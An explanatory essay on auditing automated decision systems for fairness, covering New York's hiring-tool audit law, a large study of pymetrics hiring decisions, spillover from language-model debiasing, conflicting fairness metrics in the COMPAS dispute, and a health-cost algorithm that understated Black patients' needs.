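Audits of hiring tools in the United States usually rely on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 can prompt a discrimination investigation. The hiring screen's ratio of 0.45 is well below this threshold.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate, among other things, impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. An audit under this law would catch the program that accepted only men from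 group X and women from group Y, because two of its four ratios would be zero.

The rules require no ratios for age or disability and set no minimum ratio that a tool must reach. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% of applicants learns little from this comparison, because two groups can have equal shares above the median and very different shares in the top 5%.

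An audit can also leave out the ratios for small groups. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York contains an invented example with 2,571 applicants. Every ratio for sex alone or race alone is at least 0.84. Among combinations of the two, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. They make up 0.7% of the data, and the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group below 2%. If the auditor omitted theirs, no published ratio would be below 0.8. The auditor would still have to explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could work out the ratio.

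Pooling data can hide much larger groups. In the same example, the auditor merges data the vendor supplies from several employers. An employer may rely on this pooled audit if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Even an employer with three years of ample data may rely on it, although it would learn more about its own decisions from an audit of those alone.

Enforcement has also been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

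### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) made it clearer how much pooling can hide. It studies real decisions by one vendor's hiring tools. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to tell the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not, and those it did not recommend probably had little chance of an interview. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

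In the pooled data, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because American guidelines define discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

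| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, of those with enough data | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the study used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the study would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to flagged positions, but the 26% figure is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is higher.

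An average can hide these positions through cancellation or dilution. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, gave Dunham the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. If the model selects 60% of that group for warehouse jobs and 40% for finance jobs, selects another group at the reverse rates, and equal numbers apply to both jobs, each group's overall rate is 50%. Dilution can hide a bias even when no job favours the group. If the model selects 60% of both groups for nine jobs, but 60% of one group and 30% of the other for a tenth, and equal numbers apply to each job, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95.

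Bana said the study found roughly the pattern in her example, but dilution probably explains much of the masking. Only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so strong reversals in that direction were rare. Grouping the positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal the problem either, since only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants.

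Combining race with sex produced a larger contrast. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women as a whole, so an audit by sex alone would have found almost no adverse impact. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This share is higher than the one for all Black applicants partly, perhaps, because of the method. The ratio compares each group with the most selected one, and the highest selection rate among eight groups tends to be higher than the highest among four. Black men's share was also high, at 35.4%, so race seems to account for most of the disparity.

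These figures do not show that the rejected applicants were better suited to the jobs, or that any employer broke the law. The study had no independent measure of who was qualified, and adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving discrimination. Well over half of the applicants did not report being in any of the four racial groups, so the count of affected positions is probably too low. Results may differ for other vendors, especially those whose tools process CVs. Still, adverse impact appeared in use even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Outside researchers, whose work pymetrics funded, had confirmed that seven of its models included a constraint for this purpose.

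In the same data, the tools rejected some people from every position they applied for, a harm that no comparison between groups would record. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions. If each application had carried an independent 41.8% risk of rejection, the average in the study, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. One explanation is that the models reused the same gameplay results for up to 330 days, so a person who scored badly with one model often scored badly with the next. Some of these people may have been weak candidates, but when Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. An applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

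### When reducing one bias changes another

When a developer changes a model to reduce one bias, the change can also affect other biases. These side effects can be good, as when training on HateCheck improved accuracy for groups that the training examples had left out. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, looked for harmful ones. They applied four bias-reduction methods to ten language models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession in turn, and measured all four biases each time.

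StereoSet is a benchmark in which each example has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, one continuation fits a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one goes against it (he went to college and teaches) and one is irrelevant (dogs have funny tails). The benchmark's three scores depend on which continuations the model assigns a higher probability.

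- The coherence score is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the irrelevant one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the opposite one. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score is coherence × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The ideal is 100.

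Multiplying the scores prevents a model from doing well by being neutral and incoherent, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, as some invented cases show.

| | Coherence | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| After a mild intervention | 80 | 55 | 72 |
| After a strong intervention | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Random ranking of the continuations | 67 | 50 | 67 |

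The mild intervention halves the model's lean towards stereotypes without changing the combined score. The strong one removes it completely but lowers the score. So a fall in the combined score for religion need not mean that the model has become more prejudiced. The last row also shows that a good score is close to a useless one. Chand and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing, but under their formula it is about 67, because the irrelevant continuation comes first in only a third of random rankings.

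Two of the four methods change the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers feed the model pairs such as "He is" and "She is", find the main direction in which the activations differ, and remove the component along that direction from one layer or from the last five. A third method, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's parameters so that it gives equal probability to stereotyped and opposite continuations. The fourth tells the model in the prompt to avoid the stereotype.

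Ten models, four methods and four target biases gave 160 interventions. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of them. Testing each intervention on the three untargeted biases gave another 480 evaluations, and the combined score worsened significantly in 31.5% of these. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant declines in only about 2.5% of evaluations, so most of these declines were probably real. The two percentages do not show that the methods did more harm than good, because they leave out the untargeted scores that improved.

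The average results were poor too. Interventions against profession bias lowered the combined score for profession by 3.16 points. Those against racial bias lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for profession by 3.20. Much of this may be due to lost coherence, which fell in seven of the ten models, most sharply in the smaller ones. But when Chand and colleagues looked at the stereotype score alone, they still found many cases where the targeted bias fell while bias elsewhere rose.

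BiasEdit looked best on that narrower measure, lowering the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other methods. But the study counted any reduction as a success, even one that would leave the model further from the ideal score of 50, such as a fall from 52 to 40.

Chand and colleagues suggest that spillover happens because models represent these concepts in overlapping ways. Texts about religion often mention ethnicity and gender roles, so a model trained on them may not store religion separately. For the methods that remove a direction, simple geometry shows how this could matter. Let h be the model's activations, v the direction for gender and r the direction for religion, where v and r have length 1. Removing gender gives

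h′ = h − (h·v)v

and the component along the religion direction becomes

h′·r = h·r − (h·v)(v·r)

The last term is zero for every input only if the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose v·r is 0.3, the gender component is 2 and the religion component is 1. Removing the gender component then unintentionally reduces the religion component to 0.4. This could make the model more or less prejudiced, depending on how it uses the religion component.

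This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A direct test would measure the overlap between directions and check whether it predicts which biases change. The geometry also doesn't explain why changing the prompt causes spillover, since that removes no direction. Chand and colleagues found the largest spillovers, both good and bad, for religion, but the benchmark had only 78 religion examples. One changed answer moves that stereotype score by 1.3 points, so some of the large spillovers may be noise.

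All ten models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and several were already old in 2025. Larger models seemed to lose less coherence, so current commercial models may be less affected by debiasing. Researchers also dispute whether many of StereoSet's examples describe harmful stereotypes. The study is good evidence that a debiasing method can have side effects in small models and a good reason to look for them in large ones, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they would occur in large models.

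### Classes that robust training leaves behind

Robust accuracy is also an average, and accuracy on some classes of image can fall far below it. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. The classifier correctly identified 67% of automobiles but only 17% of cats in images altered to fool it. On unaltered images, the figures were 93% and 65%. Ordinary training did not produce such a gap on unaltered images, so adversarial training had introduced it. The paper's theoretical explanation is that adversarial training reduces accuracy most in classes that were already hard to tell from others.

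Average robust accuracy can rise while one class gets worse. If adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 4 points in each of nine classes and lowers it by 16 in the tenth, the average rises by 2 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, which would be possible even with one class at 30% and the other nine averaging about 80%. Whether this matters depends on the class. A driver-assistance system that recognises most road signs under attack but not stop signs would be dangerous, even with a high average.

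Later methods try to prevent the disparity. In *CFA* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues found that different classes do best with different training settings, including the strength of the simulated attack. They adjusted these settings for each class and reported better overall robustness and a smaller gap between classes. Improving the average therefore doesn't have to make the weaker classes less robust, but a developer who never measures robustness for those classes has no reason to use such a method.

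### Choosing what else to test

An auditor should list the subgroups before seeing the results, because it is always possible to find a group afterwards that did badly by chance. The list should start with legally protected traits and pairs of traits that might matter together, such as sex and ethnicity or sex and age. It should also include the settings in which people encounter the system, such as positions and employers for a hiring tool or hospitals for a medical model. For an image classifier, the classes play a similar role.

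The auditor next checks whether each subgroup is large enough to give a reliable result. Near a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for 30 people, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 12 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 30 people. The auditor should report such a subgroup's counts and call the result inconclusive, because leaving it out or recording a pass would be misleading. Collecting more data, or combining several years of results for the same position, may give a conclusive result.

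A planned list will miss some combinations, so a computer search is worth adding when there are enough data. The auditor can split the data in half, use one half to look for traits and combinations that predict rejection, and test the worst subgroups on the other half. A gap that reappears in the second half is unlikely to be an accident of the search, because that half was not used to choose the subgroups. With many subgroups, the auditor should also correct for the number of tests, as Bommasani and colleagues did. The uncorrected results should be published too, because correcting reduces false alarms but also misses some real gaps.

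A developer who tries to reduce one bias should run the same tests on other attributes, before and after the change. The most important ones to test are those that often appear with the target in the training data or in people's lives, as religion does with ethnicity. At least one should have no obvious connection to the target. If bias on that attribute worsens as much as on the others, general damage to the model is a more likely explanation than a link between two biases. The developer should also report coherence and bias separately, so that readers can distinguish general damage from a change in bias.

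Finally, the report should state how many people the analysis left out because their sex, race or other relevant trait was unknown. New York requires this for its audits. In the pymetrics data, the analysis by race left out 62% of applicants. If a tool treats those people differently from people whose traits are known, the published ratios will not show it.

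## Do other definitions of the same property agree?

Suppose the company replaces its hiring screen with a better one. The new screen selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. It satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity, while the old screen satisfied neither. But it selects 20% of the unqualified applicants in group A and only 5% of those in group B, so an unqualified applicant in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B.

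In group A, the program selects 400 of the 500 qualified people and 100 of the 500 unqualified, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it selects 160 of the 200 qualified people and 40 of the 800 unqualified, a false positive rate of 5%. The company can't close this gap with a better program, because any program with the same precision and true positive rates would have the same false positive rates for these groups.

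### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova published the identity that connects these rates. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and PPV its precision. A group of N people contains pN qualified people, and the program selects TPR × pN of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified ones. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

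FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If the two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends on the base rate alone. The company could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% by selecting only 25 unqualified people from that group, but precision would then be 94% in group A and 80% in group B.

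Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and a similar conflict arises there. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
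- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible. A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the base rate. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of the others. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

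y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x is 0.7 in both groups, y must be 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B. The same x and y can fit two different base rates only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on a computer producing the scores, so a panel of human recruiters would face the same conflict.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show this with an equation that splits a difference between groups into parts. For selection rates, it becomes

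gap in selection rates = p_A × (gap in TPR) + (1 − p_A) × (gap in FPR) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The original hiring screen's 24-point gap splits into 10 − 1 + 15, where the 15 comes from the difference in base rates. (Swapping the groups in the formula raises that part to about 22, so the split isn't unique, but base rates account for most of the gap either way.) Equalized odds makes the first two parts zero. To achieve demographic parity as well, the company would have to make the last part zero, which means selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery does.

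*The Pokémon Theorem* takes its name from a broader theorem, that no finite list of satisfied criteria can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion checks one way in which the two groups' data might differ. For example, two groups can have the same average score but different spreads, and if the spreads also match, the scores can still differ in some other way. If the groups' data differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference.

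That criterion may not correspond to any harm, though, because the proof constructs it to detect whatever difference remains. In an experiment on COMPAS data, the remaining difference became too small to measure after only two criteria, but these were chosen mathematically as the best two and aren't ones an auditor would normally use. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but it gives little reason to expect every extra metric to reveal a serious problem.

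### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

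| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended, out of all) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate (flagged, out of those who did not reoffend) | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, out of those who reoffended) | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision (reoffended, out of those flagged) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

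ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Each was right by its own metric. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at the cutoff for a high score and at every higher cutoff, but that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants at every cutoff.

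In the identity, the factor p ÷ (1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even with equal precision and true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mostly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders. With equal precision, the base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates if it had caught a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

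A program can satisfy a metric for race and fail it for sex, which also weakens Northpointe's argument. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that less than 50% of women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision, which is the share of flagged people who reoffended. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the precision figures in the table are probably too high for both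 groups.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think ProPublica used the wrong kind of metric. In their view, a fair decision treats people with the same risk in the same way, and error rates will usually differ between groups even when a court does that.

Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone with a risk of 50% or more. Group X contains 100 people with a risk of 60% and 100 with a risk of 20%. Group Y contains 50 people with a risk of 60% and 150 with a risk of 20%. The court detains 100 people from group X, of whom 40 would not have reoffended. Of the 100 it releases from that group, 80 don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 ÷ 120 = 33%. The same calculation for group Y gives 20 ÷ 140 = 14%. Nobody is treated differently because of their group, yet a defendant in group X who would not have reoffended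 is more than twice as likely to be detained as one in group Y.

To equalize these rates, the court would have to release some of the riskier people in group X or detain some of the safer people in group Y. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so it reflects how risk is spread within a group as well as where the court sets the cutoff.

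The argument depends on the court knowing the risks, but real programs only estimate them. If COMPAS overestimated the risk of some Black defendants because it lacked a relevant fact about them, that mistake could cause unequal error rates. A reader who sees only the error rates can't tell the two explanations apart, and knowing the precision wouldn't be enough either. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could ignore applicants' incomes and credit histories and judge them only by neighbourhood. Its scores might be perfectly calibrated, but it would still refuse loans to reliable people who live in poor areas.

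Better information helps on either view. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from applying a single cutoff to people's true risk, and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. So when two metrics disagree, it makes sense to check whether the developer could collect better data before choosing which metric to sacrifice.

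### Settling for approximate fairness

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few people would call a program unfair over a difference of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are mathematically possible when the groups may differ slightly. They found many when they allowed differences of up to 5 points and the groups' base rates were less than about 20 points apart.

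The base rates in the hiring example differ by 30 points, but a program could still keep every gap within 5 points. It could select 400 qualified and 35 unqualified people from group A, and 170 qualified and 25 unqualified people from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 7.0% | 3.1% | 3.9 points |
| Precision | 92.0% | 87.2% | 4.8 points |

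This program would classify 90.5% of applicants correctly, compared with 85% for the original screen. The gaps are small partly because it makes few errors. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that a score can almost meet their three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. Although the gaps are within the tolerance, an unqualified applicant is more than twice as likely to be selected in group A as in group B.

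Bell and colleagues also looked for such selections in five real datasets. They used a computer to search for ways to select a set number of people while keeping all three gaps small and capping precision at 70%. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women were about 4 points apart, this was possible for every number of people they tried. For a Ukrainian language exam it was never possible, although the base rates were only about 6 points apart (4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students). The identity depends on the ratio between the base rates, which can be large even when the difference in points is small if the outcome is rare.

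These experiments show that fair selections exist, but not that a developer could find them. The computer chose people using their true outcomes, which a hiring program or a court never has in advance.

### How often metrics disagree in practice

Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, trained a simple model on each of seven datasets and tested it on 26 fairness metrics. They used common thresholds: a model passed if the difference between groups was at most 0.1 or, for metrics based on ratios, if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2. The share of metrics a model failed ranged from 23% for students' grades to 77% for survival on the *Titanic*, and was 54% for the COMPAS data. The model trained on the COMPAS data passed on the gap in false discovery rates (1 minus precision) but failed on the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, the same disagreement between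 metrics as in the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica.

These percentages exaggerate the disagreement. Six of the metrics passed nearly every model, and another, the plain selection rate, failed every model because it doesn't compare groups. Some contradictions were between metrics calculated from the same two numbers. On the students' grades, for example, the difference between the two selection rates passed but their ratio failed.

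Majumder and colleagues then sorted the 26 metrics into seven clusters, based on how closely their values moved together across repeated runs, and recommended testing one metric from each. This is a sensible way to avoid redundant tests, but metrics that move together in seven datasets can diverge in an eighth. One cluster contains both demographic parity and equal opportunity, yet when the hiring company made 100 more offers in group B, it equalized the true positive rates and still had a 14-point gap in selection rates.

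The most popular metric can also hide a disparity on its own. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that researchers most often use the average odds difference and its variants, which appeared in 26 of the studies it covered. The basic form averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so gaps with opposite signs can partly cancel. In the original hiring screen, the gaps (group B minus group A) are −20 and +2 points. Their average is −9 points, which is within the usual limit of 10, but a variant that ignores the signs gives 11 points and fails. Only two studies used counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received a different decision if they had belonged to another group, so conflicts between it and the group metrics are rarely found.

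A more recent study, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, April 2026), is much less convincing. Alsayed tested two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. He compared false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy across four groups, and combined the disagreements into an index where 0 means perfect agreement. Across five cutoffs from 0.20 to 0.28, the index fell only from 1.14 to 1.10 for FaceNet and ranged from 1.05 to 0.99 for ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that the metrics disagree substantially whichever model or cutoff a developer uses.

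The groups, however, were people whose names began with A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z, so the results contain no information about race, sex or age. The index also seems flawed, because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, but the published formula doesn't reverse either one. In one results table, all three metrics rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Applying the formula to that table as written gives about 0.9, and reversing accuracy first gives about 0.02. The high values could therefore come largely from metrics that agree. The table also lists 90% accuracy for a group whose error rates of 5% and 3% imply at least 95%, so it contains an error.

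### Robustness to one attack and not another

Robustness scores can disagree for a different reason. Robust training teaches a classifier to handle only the kinds of altered images it was trained on, so it may fail on others.

The two common limits on an attack show how this happens, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Suppose a small photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A per-pixel limit might let an attacker change every value by up to 8/255. A limit on the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) might be 0.5. Under the total limit, an attacker could change a single value by 0.5, which is far more than the per-pixel limit allows. But that attacker could change only about 250 values by 8/255 each, while the per-pixel limit would allow that change to all 3,072.

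A defence can also look strong because the test was weak. Many attacks calculate which small change would increase the classifier's error most, make that change, and repeat. Some defences only disrupt this calculation, for example by adding random steps or rounding the image. These attacks then fail, but an attack that works around the disruption can still find images that the classifier gets wrong. One warning sign is a classifier that stays accurate even when the attacker may change the image without limit, since such an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck.

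Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on how well a classifier would do against the best possible attack. A tester who has run several attacks should report the share of images the classifier got right under all of them. If a classifier keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 55% under another, it may have classified anywhere from 15% to 55% of the images correctly under both. No mathematical constraint prevents a classifier from resisting both attacks, but fairness metrics can conflict mathematically, so someone usually has to choose which ones to satisfy.

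### Choosing a metric for a decision

Research papers give developers little help with this choice. In the survey by Roth and colleagues, 59 of the 74 papers did not recommend how to use their metrics when developing a system, and only one explained concretely how to use a metric to get a better system overall.

It makes sense to start with the costs of each kind of mistake. If correct decisions count as zero, the rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel derive says to act when the probability of the outcome is at least

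cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If the ratio is 2.6, a court should act on any risk above about 28%, but if it is 15, the threshold falls to about 6%, which would probably include almost every defendant in Broward County. People who disagree that much about how bad each error is will disagree about the system whichever fairness metric they use.

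The next step is to work out who each mistake harms. A false positive that gets a defendant wrongly detained mostly harms the defendant, while a false negative that keeps a student from getting needed tutoring harms the student. The first metric should compare how often the groups suffer the more serious mistake. The second should be one that can get worse while the first looks good.

| Decision | Mistake that hurts the person most | First metric | Second metric |
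|---|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | Detaining someone who would not reoffend | False positive rate | Precision |
| Extra tutoring | Missing a student who needs it | True positive rate | Selection rate |
| Shortlisting for a job | Rejecting a qualified applicant | True positive rate | Selection rate |
| Risk score for a doctor to read | Treating a patient on the basis of a misleading score | Calibration | Error rates at the cutoff used |

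Some of these choices are debatable. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring. An employer that distrusts its records of who was qualified has a good reason to agree, because selection rates don't depend on those records. The company should choose a metric before it sees any results, because otherwise it can pick whichever came out best. If it also publishes each group's counts, anyone can calculate other group metrics based on those decisions.

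The people affected could also take part in the choice. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute fought too much over metrics and discussed the examples behind them too little. It proposes that each interested party collect its own test cases and set its own pass mark. Defence lawyers might bring the records of people who were flagged but never reoffended, and victims' groups might bring those of people who were released and reoffended. COMPAS might well have failed both tests, but the two sides would then have argued about particular cases and how many such mistakes they would accept.

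## Does the test measure the harm it is named after?

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which metric to apply to COMPAS, but both treated a new arrest as proof that a defendant had reoffended. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS also defines reoffending this way. The definition misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and counts false arrests as crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, every rate in the dispute is off by an unknown amount, and choosing a different metric will not reveal the error.

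Comparing COMPAS with a second risk score trained on arrests might not reveal it either, because the two would probably agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement creates a false sense of security.

### How to check a measurement

Social scientists first ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience. A program that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the program was probably measuring something else.

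A reliable measurement can still be wrong. A company that counts arrests, or recruiters' approvals, may get the same answer every year and make the same mistake every year. Construct validity concerns this second problem, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies six of them to an imagined test of gender bias in a chatbot. (It leaves out hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity.)

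| Aspect | What a good test of gender bias would show |
|---|---|
| Face validity | A chatbot that openly insults women gets a bad score |
| Content validity | The questions cover the kinds of gender bias that matter, and nothing else |
| Convergent validity | Chatbots rank in a similar order on other sound tests of gender bias |
| Discriminant validity | The score doesn't mainly reflect reading ability or a habit of refusing |
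| Predictive validity | Chatbots with good scores write less biased stories and references |
| Consequential validity | Using the score to choose or train chatbots doesn't harm the people it should protect |

Most published scores come with evidence for only one or two of these kinds of validity. Face validity is the easiest to establish and the weakest, because a bad measurement often looks plausible.

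### A health program that predicted cost

American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its program and asked doctors to consider everyone in the top 45%.

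The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did not use race. Cost seems a sensible stand-in for need, since sick people's care usually costs more and insurers keep good records of costs.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
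| Chronic conditions at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who compared scores with costs would have passed this software. Black and white patients with the same score had costs within about 4% of each other, so the scores were well calibrated. Obermeyer and colleagues say that by this metric "one could call the algorithm unbiased". But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

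This happened because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting transport or time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices also reduced the care Black patients received.

A little algebra shows why the check against costs had to miss this. Suppose each chronic condition costs an average of k dollars a year, where k differs between groups. If a score R predicts cost correctly in both groups, then

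average number of conditions at score R = R ÷ k

If each condition cost $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients (invented figures), a score of $8,000 would mean 4 conditions for a white patient and 5 for a Black patient. Better cost prediction would not have helped. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract of the same research, explains that if one group costs less at the same level of illness, software that predicts costs accurately for both groups must be biased about health.

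To see how much the bias mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no program can know in advance, so the 46.5% figure is more useful for judging the size of the problem than for predicting what new software would achieve. A second experiment is more useful for that prediction. The researchers trained one program to predict total cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the first and 26.7% under the second.

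When the label is wrong, the task metric can mislead as badly as the fairness metric. The patients that the second program ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost program, so a hospital that measured accuracy by cost would have concluded that the fairer program was worse.

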